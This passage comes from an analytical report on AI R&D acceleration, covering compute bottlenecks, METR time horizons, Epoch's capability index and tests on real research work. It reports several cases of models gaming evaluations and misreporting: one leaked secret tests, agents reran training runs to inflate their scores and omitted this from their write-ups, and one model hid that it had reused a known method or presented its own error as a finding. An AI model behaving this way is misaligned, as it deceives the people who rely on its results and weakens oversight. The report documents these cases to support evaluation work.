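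Any work that only people can do sets a further limit. If humans must do a fixed 10% of the old work, Amdahl's law caps research at ten times the old speed, no matter how many AI researchers there are. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore distinguishes between improvements that make AI labour cheaper and improvements that shrink the share of tasks only people can do. Making AI labour cheaper yields smaller and smaller speedups if the human share stays the same, but cutting that share from 10% to 5% would double the cap. By design, the paper leaves out limits from training and experiment compute.

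Naam estimated in September 2026 that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On the simplest reading, a loop that weak would speed up progress a little before its effect faded. A 10% improvement in AI would lead to a further 1 to 2%, then a fraction of a percent more, for a total of 11 to 12.5%.

METR's findings, published six weeks later, make such a weak feedback loop less plausible, at least for Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR looked or how far ahead the finding applies. A doubled pace could also come from a single large uplift with little feedback. The pace should then start to slow as the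 easy ideas run out, unless new models keep adding to the uplift.

### Can experiments keep up?

The strongest theoretical argument against a runaway acceleration is that AI can replace researchers but not the chips they need for experiments. If a laboratory added a million AI researchers without adding chips, experiments would wait a long time for chips to become available. The wait would be even longer because the AI researchers also need chips to run.

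How much this matters depends on another elasticity of substitution, between labour and computing power. If it is 1 or more, enough labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, extra labour can speed research up only to a limit. If labour and compute start out equally important, that limit is a factor of 16 at an elasticity of 0.8 and a factor of 2 at an elasticity of 0.5. At an elasticity near 0, extra labour would achieve almost nothing.

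Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate this elasticity from data on AI companies, and got opposite results from two models. In their basic model, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so limited compute need not slow self-improvement. In the second, the elasticity is close to 0, and AI researchers would achieve little without more compute.

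The second model accounts for the fact that experiments on the largest AI models require more and more computing power. Suppose a company has ten times as many chips as before, but its best AI model also takes ten times as much computing power to train. The basic model counts this as ten times the research compute, while in the second model the company can run no more full-scale experiments than before. Which model is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, and that probably varies from idea to idea. Epoch AI has examined the hypothesis that the most important algorithmic advances depend on large amounts of compute. If they do, researchers could easily overlook them in small experiments.

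Whitfill and Wu say that poor data on wages and research compute limit their analysis, and they hope to run randomised trials. Greenblatt thinks the relationship between labour and compute is close to Cobb-Douglas, with an elasticity of substitution of about 1, at least until either has grown about thirtyfold.

The acceleration at Anthropic provides a rough check on these estimates. If algorithms supply two thirds of total progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast to double it. If labour and compute start out equally important, more AI labour alone could achieve this only if the elasticity were above about 0.57. An elasticity near 0 is therefore hard to reconcile with METR's view that AI caused most of the acceleration, but it is consistent with Tadepalli's view that experiment compute grew as well.

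AI labour can also make more efficient use of existing chips. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting program left a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against expecting similar gains in real training. Even a much smaller gain would let researchers run more experiments without buying more chips.

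The supply of chips is also growing. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which in Greenblatt's formula adds about 60% to research effort annually even without better AI. Much of that increase only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A shortage of experiments is therefore more likely to limit the acceleration to a few times the old pace than to stop progress. The exact multiple depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured precisely.

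### Extrapolating uplift

The AI Futures Project uses uplift in a different way, to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive. Lifland and colleagues take the current coding uplift at AI companies, subtract 1 and assume the remainder doubles at regular intervals. They subtract 1 because an uplift of 1 means AI is no help. An engineer whose uplift rises from 1.5 to 2 works a third faster, but the benefit of AI doubles from 0.5 to 1.

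The simple version of their method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for the benefit (the uplift minus 1), and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The benefit therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Months until an Automated Coder |
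|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Benefit doubles every 3.5 months | 15 |
| Benefit doubles every 8 months | 34 |
| Current uplift is only 1.04 | 44 |

The method's main advantage is that its answer barely depends on the exact uplift an Automated Coder would provide, so it avoids the uncertainty about what time horizon to require.

The doubling time matters more and is harder to measure. In Anthropic's staff surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

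Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but the authors reply that a steady bias would not create a rising trend. That is fair, but the trend is very sensitive to the first survey. If the true uplift at the start was 1.5 instead of 1.25 and the final figure was right, the benefit grew only sixfold. Small errors matter most when the uplift is close to 1, as it was in the first survey.

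Amdahl's law is another reason for caution. To become 20 times as fast at coding, engineers have to hand over at least 95% of their old coding work to AI, including the parts it does worst. Uplift might rise early as AI takes over the easy parts, then slow down when only the hard ones remain. Lifland and colleagues instead expect uplift to grow somewhat faster than exponentially.

Their full model uses the uplift trend to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, then simulates how AI research reaches that level, including the help researchers get from AI along the way. In August 2026 they changed the simulation so that better algorithms have no effect until a company trains a new model. This made very fast accelerations less likely, since even a perfect research team has to wait for training runs to finish.

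### From AI research to other fields

All of these calculations concern AI research, so they don't address Tadepalli's objection about data from other fields. The AI Futures model assumes that once AI outdoes AI researchers, more of the same research will produce AI that matches top experts at almost everything. Anything that speeds up AI research would then bring this broader AI closer. But if Tadepalli's objection holds, AI might also need data from each field, which it could collect only as fast as that field allows.

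AI research is unusually well suited to automation in that a laboratory can train many small models in a day and have a computer score each one. Testing a new way of teaching children to read takes at least until the end of the school year, and being a thousand times better at machine learning would not shorten the wait. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck of this kind plausible but has not worked out the argument in detail.

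Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts the opposite, that an AI able to do AI research by itself would have skills that transfer to the rest of science. It also suggests that judgment may improve like any other ability, and mentions that models were once bad at explaining why a joke is funny but later became good at it. That improvement didn't require waiting years for new data, though, because people had already written down many jokes.

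Automated researchers could also work on the shortage of data. People become experts after reading and seeing far less than a large model takes in during training, so it must be possible to learn as much from less data. If better algorithms achieved that, AI might match experts in law, accounting or medical diagnosis using records that already exist. New medical discoveries would still have to wait for trials, as they do when human experts make them.

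This reply is good for fields where experts write down most of what they know, but much weaker for surgery or negotiation, where much of the skill is unrecorded and an AI might have to learn it one real operation or negotiation at a time.

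## Benchmark trends in time horizons and capability indices

A single benchmark can't show whether AI progress is speeding up over several years. It can distinguish between models only while their scores are well away from 0% and 100%, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that models now improve too fast to stay in that range for long. To get around this, METR converts test results into hours of human work, while Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score.

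### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long people take to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to complete them as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to a very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one engineer takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours.

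*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 set and reports that humans typically attempted each one about four times. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate of the time instead.

Next, METR has the model try each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR then fits a curve to them:

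log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *α* and *β* are the numbers that best fit the model's results. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds by the same factor.

Suppose that factor is two, and the model succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 1 to 1 at eight hours, 2 to 1 at four hours (a 67% chance) and 4 to 1 at two hours (an 80% chance), so its 50% time horizon is eight hours and its 80% time horizon is two hours. It would still succeed a third of the time on 16-hour tasks.

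METR (2026) describes the time horizon as an amount of serial human labour, meaning work that several people could not easily split up. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times. The time horizon is not the length of time an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

A model can consistently solve some tasks near its 50% time horizon and consistently fail others of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

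### A faster trend since 2024

METR first estimated in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth was already speeding up by then. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, compared with about 210 days over the longer period. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 revision, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold a year before 2024.

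Small differences in doubling time soon add up.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | A one-hour time horizon after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 3.3 hours | 11 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 10 hours | 100 hours |

The next table gives estimates for individual models. METR changed its tasks and methods over this period, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

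| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours (95% interval 8.5 to 55) |
| GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | About a working week |

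Even people who follow the measure closely expected less. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. The old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called those forecasts much too conservative. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra reached the top of Cotra's range months before the end of the year.

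### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used until the autumn. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took contractors eight hours or less. According to Cotra, who now works at METR, only 19 software tasks in the newer set took people longer than eight hours by METR's estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few long tasks left for a model to fail, one or two results can greatly change where the curve crosses 50%, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours.

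Adding longer tasks takes a lot of skilled work. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, and some will fail. Asking experts to estimate the time takes less work but is less accurate. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example from a person who wrote one of the tasks. METR's data listed 18 hours for the easy version of that task and 10 hours for the hard version.

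Models also cheat on the tests used to measure their abilities. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR found that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. The problem may grow as models get better at programming, since they also get better at finding flaws in tests.

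In November, METR responded to these difficulties in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

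METR also tested judgment, which a program can't score. The models designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. They also graded philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

Every model fails METR's new tests, so they can't yet show a trend, but they could become more informative than another doubling of the time horizon. If models began to design evaluations that METR wanted to use, that would be direct evidence that progress on checkable work carries over to research judgment, and much stronger evidence than success on longer coding tasks.

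### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the need for human times. It uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed to compare people who have taken different exams. Each model has an unknown ability *C*, and each benchmark has an unknown difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

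1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

For example, a model that scores 88% on an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 has an ability of about 2. If the same model scores 27% on a harder benchmark with the same slope, that benchmark has a difficulty of about 3. A newer model that scores 73% on the harder benchmark has an ability of about 4, even if nobody has tested it on the easy one. Enough overlapping scores can put models from 2022 and 2026 on the same scale.

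The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. But a change in the number of points gained per year can still show that progress has sped up or slowed down.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
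| GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | 166 |

Epoch AI found that growth in the best score nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to 15.5. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by about 40% in October 2024. Both changes came roughly when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

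Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the idea more thoroughly. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later models. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, a steady trend predicted poorly, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

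Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, WeirdML V2. On it, a model gets five attempts to submit working code for a machine-learning problem and can't use outside tools. Companies had not focused on training models for such conditions, which might explain the difference. But Epoch AI had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

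The 2024 acceleration is strong evidence that AI progress can change pace, but AI doing AI research contributed little to it. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic merged. People found a better way to train models, and progress on these tests nearly doubled in speed. So another acceleration on a public chart would not by itself show that AI had caused it.

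We also can't tell from the data whether the pace increased once or is still increasing. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted later models about as well as the two straight lines did. One of the eight candidates was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Which curve is right matters more to someone who expects a transformation within months than the speed in any one year, but the curves differ mostly in their future values.

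A single score also hides uneven progress. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI when Epoch AI tested it, at 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164.

### Did Claude Mythos Preview mark a second break?

In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview looked like the start of another acceleration. The AI Futures Project considered it unusually good for its date. In its October assessment, METR used Anthropic's internal version of the ECI as part of the basis for its estimate that the company's progress had roughly doubled since October 2025.

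The model's time horizon is too uncertain to settle the matter. If horizons double every four months, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February would grow to about 17 hours by April. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours is close to that, but its interval of 8.5 to 55 hours is consistent with either a disappointing model or a huge leap.

Later models give better evidence of a break, because a lasting one should put them above the old trend too. The best public ECI score rose from 154 in November 2025 to 166 by October 2026, or 13 to 14 points a year, slightly below the 15.5 that Epoch AI had found since 2024. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth a year, the same rate that *METR Time Horizons* had given in January. That post expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing power. By November the time-horizon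 trend showed neither a slowdown nor a second break.

This does not contradict METR's finding about Anthropic. Different companies hold the best public score at different times, so one company can speed up without changing the overall trend. In November 2025 Anthropic's best released model was four points behind Google's, and Fable 5.1 was only two points behind OpenAI's. Companies also don't release some of their strongest models. But the claim that the whole field doubled its pace in 2026 needs evidence other than these public scores.

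Judging a trend from consecutive releases is risky. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5 with a time horizon about 2.4 times as long, which implies a doubling time of 58 days. At that rate, time horizons would grow almost 80-fold in a year, but they grew about eightfold in the ten or eleven months between Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI guarded against this problem in its April study by removing single models or short stretches of data and checking whether another curve then did better. Its finding of an acceleration in 2024 held across four ways of choosing which releases to include.

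### Is an hour always the same amount of progress?

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to all such charts. A one-degree rise in temperature is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, but nobody has a scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement in AI. A straight line on one scale could be a curve on another, equally reasonable scale. This is a serious problem for any claim that general AI ability is growing exponentially. It matters less for a narrower claim, such as that models now complete certain programming tasks that take people ten times as long as the tasks they completed a year ago.

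METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by letting the data determine the relationship, and their versions were better than METR's at predicting results they had held back. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Elsewhere the relationship was close to METR's assumption. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

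That correction makes recent progress look better. Doubling the time horizon took a smaller gain in ability between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 59 minutes, so some of the growth before 2025 was easier to achieve. Each doubling since then has required a larger gain. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

The times that METR assigns to tasks are another source of error. Transformer complains that they come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much errors in these times could matter. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every time horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the time horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than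 10% in every version of the analysis.

The doubling time is more reliable because it depends on ratios. If METR's engineers were all twice as fast as typical ones, every time horizon would be half as long as it should be, but the growth rate from one model to the next would be the same. An error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time, though. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger engineers. If METR did, the long tasks would take an ordinary engineer even longer than METR thinks, and the true trend would be faster.

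METR's own revisions have mostly changed the level too. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with new tasks in January, most results stayed within the earlier intervals. In March, METR (2026) fixed a statistical mistake, which cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older models. A 20% cut equals about a third of a doubling, or just over a month of progress at the current rate.

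However, individual estimates can be odd. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its 50% time horizon was only 59 minutes because failing every task between two and four hours lowered the whole curve. With so few tasks in that range, a company could greatly increase its models' measured time horizons by training them on a few of the right topics.

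### Tidy tasks and trained models

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, while real work usually depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of an existing codebase. METR therefore compares the people it times to new hires, and someone who knows the project might finish a two-hour task much faster. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

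Other evidence supports this. Naam found far shorter time horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of the top two models on the ECI met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

METR replies that it has found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting levels. If real work is harder by a constant factor, the benchmark trend is still informative, and the main error is in the dates. For example, if a model's time horizon on real work were a thirtieth of its time horizon on METR's tasks, and both grew tenfold a year, real work would lag by about 18 months. But if the gap is widening, as Naam thinks, the delay is not fixed, and agents could reach a one-month time horizon on the benchmark while still struggling with an ordinary afternoon's work.

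Training could cause such a widening gap, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a benchmark can score. Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found acceleration cover mostly programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately targeted. The gains are real, because customers also want code that passes its tests, but they might not extend to work that can't be checked against a test or a known answer.

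### A model's best and its usual performance

A model that can solve a task once may not be able to solve it every time. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, but Cotra counts only four that it solved reliably.

Occasional mistakes matter more on long jobs. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and never notices an error, it completes a 20-step job only 54% of the time. In practice, agents catch many of their own mistakes, especially when they can run tests, so they do better than this on code. In work without such tests, an error is more likely to remain until a person finds it.

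METR can't easily measure this kind of reliability. Measuring a 99% time horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. METR expects time horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. Even if they do, the horizons themselves would be far shorter. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, a model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours has a 99% time horizon of about five minutes.

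## Tests on real work and whole research projects

A client or an employer judges a finished job as a whole, including the parts that automatic tests don't cover. To measure how much this matters in programming, METR (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet real issues from software projects. The model's code passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of the issues (95% interval 19 to 57%). METR then reviewed 15 of the changes by hand and found none that a maintainer could have merged without further work.

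That result came from a small sample and a model that is now old. Since then, several groups have given AI whole jobs or research projects and had people judge the output.

### Office work and paid projects

In the autumn of 2026, Epoch AI tried to automate some of its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, writing a short research report, building an interactive data tool and planning a research project. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

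Epoch AI graded the work with a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the items on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. In November Hong tested six models, this time including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the standard.

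The items AI misses may be the hard ones, so a score of 65% does not mean that it saves 65% of the labour. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who read only the write-up would have been misled, and finding the error would have meant checking the experiment's set-up.

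Epoch AI had also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Staff now partly automate that step. Dropping the task makes sense for a test of what AI can't yet do, but if Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, later scores will understate progress.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the index has 240 projects in 23 fields, and 45.6% of the failures were work below professional standard, while another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

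The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, going from 2.5% to 41.3% would mean going from 6 successes to 99.

A pass-or-fail score can rise this fast without an equally sudden change in ability. For example, if every project had ten requirements and an agent had to meet all of them, an agent with a 69% chance of meeting each one would complete about 2.5% of projects. An agent with a 91.5% chance would complete 41%. The failure rate on each requirement would have fallen from 31% to 8.5%, less than a fourfold drop, while the number of completed projects would have risen more than sixteenfold.

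The benefit to employers can therefore come suddenly. On the same assumptions, an agent that meets 65% of requirements finishes about 1% of jobs, and one that meets 95% finishes 60%. In February, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand his own tasks over to AI, and it failed all of them. He expected that to change by the end of the decade. The Remote Labor Index suggests that it could change a good deal sooner for some kinds of work.

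### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval measures whether AI can do the research that would make AI better, which neither of the previous tests does. An agent has to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers recently published, without having seen their paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results.

The chosen paper describes Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a way of training a language model in which the model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours (one AI chip running for 3,000 hours, or many chips for less time) and no internet access. Each had to think of a method, program it, run experiments, interpret the results and try again until it beat a strong existing method or gave up. Epoch AI then measured how much of SDPO's improvement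 over that existing method each model had matched.

Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique gave 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. But it also made training much slower, and a researcher with a fixed number of chips cares how good a model is after a given number of hours. When Epoch AI compared the scores at similar training times and left out the part of the gain that came from violating the spirit of the task, Sol's technique gave 15% of SDPO's gain.

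The part Epoch AI left out came from the agents rerunning nearly identical training runs when they stopped making progress, and keeping the best scores. Scores vary by chance between runs, so keeping the best makes even a useless method look good. If a method does nothing and its score has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level. Both agents recognised in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up omitted them.

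Both write-ups also described at length how the new method worked, although it had little effect, and barely mentioned the existing work it came from. Most of the individual statements were true, but a reader would have concluded that the agent had succeeded. If agents produce ten times as many results and laboratories have to check each one by hand, the checking could take up most of the time the agents were meant to save.

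Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished its tests, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. They could therefore no longer be tested on inventing the method, only on implementing it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO. It did not acknowledge this, although it had searched the code for the method's name. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, which suggests that implementing a good idea is difficult too.

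InnovationEval sets a high bar, because SDPO was successful enough that its inventors thought it worth publishing, and many research projects take months without finding anything comparable. A competent researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might fail too. The result shows that these agents could not produce a good published method on demand, not that they were worse than an average researcher. It also rests on a single paper. Even so, if AI could already do AI research by itself, we would expect better than 15% from one agent and nothing from the other, and the misleading write-ups are a problem at any level of ability.

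### Problems whose answers are still unpublished

Testing agents on unpublished research is one way to avoid memorised answers. R&D World describes a study that gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of an unpublished paper, with six days, $3,000 of model usage, further credit for chips, and open access to the web. A separate run used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to check whether the choice of model mattered. The questions came from two papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, and the papers' authors graded the work. They had spent months on the same questions, so they were well placed to notice mistakes that looked plausible. The method is hard to scale up because every new test needs another team willing to share its unpublished work.

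Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, METR tested it on an unpublished machine-learning problem, counting how many of five main insights it could find for itself. Mythos Preview found four and Claude Opus 4.6 found two, according to *METR*, a web page that summarises the evaluation. METR thought that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of those insights, test them and implement them. But it found that Mythos Preview judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Epoch AI later found much the same faults in Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

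These weaknesses were still visible in June. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. The tasks were too easy to show the limits of its abilities. But on a separate, open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

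By September METR was relying less on its own tests. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) mainly used information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also ran a few tasks of its own during ten working days of access. One, called Sunlight, involves doing open-ended research and writing a report. Another is a low-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

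METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results because it did so well on the speedrun. Information from Anthropic supported this view. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

METR formed that view on 23 September, before it had the much fuller access behind its October estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The two findings are compatible because full automation requires AI to do every part of the work, while a laboratory can speed up a great deal even if people still do the parts AI does worst.

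### What OpenAI's agents do unaided

Tests like these contain few tasks. OpenAI has a much larger sample because its researchers give agents work all day. In its September analysis, OpenAI used an AI system to read the records of these sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. The analysis excluded sessions with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

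The November update, OpenAI's *The jagged frontier*, counts only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. In October, agents managed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, roughly double the March figure, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, nearly triple the March figure. Success rates varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in only 25% when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports.

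The remaining 75% were not all failures, because OpenAI's count also leaves out tasks that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in once. Udinmwen (2026), in the summary of *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...*, counts them all as failures. The distinction hardly matters to whether AI can replace a researcher, but it matters a lot for uplift, because an agent that needs one correction in an afternoon still saves most of the afternoon.

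Changes in what researchers delegate could bias this trend either way. As researchers come to trust agents more, they will probably give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. They will also stop delegating tasks they learn agents do badly, which would exaggerate the improvement. Agents also had more resources. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, possibly in part because of a shift to more expensive models.

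Some evidence doesn't depend on an AI system's verdict. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knew of no other channel they had moved to. Researchers would probably have kept asking colleagues for help if the agents' answers had been useless.

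OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, so the claim does not extend to a system that directs its own research.

### Are benchmark time horizons 33 times too long?

METR estimates that the best models succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about a week, but OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half of the jobs that take a person an afternoon. Naam objects to forecasts based on time horizons because of this contrast. The ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google compare similar models at 80% reliability. Naam took the figures for staff work from OpenAI's update and Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon.

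Naam also compares the internal figures with the best model that existed on 1 September, whose benchmark scores imply an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal time horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratio of 33 is the fairer comparison because it uses the benchmark estimate for a comparable model, and using the best model instead makes the ratio four times as large.

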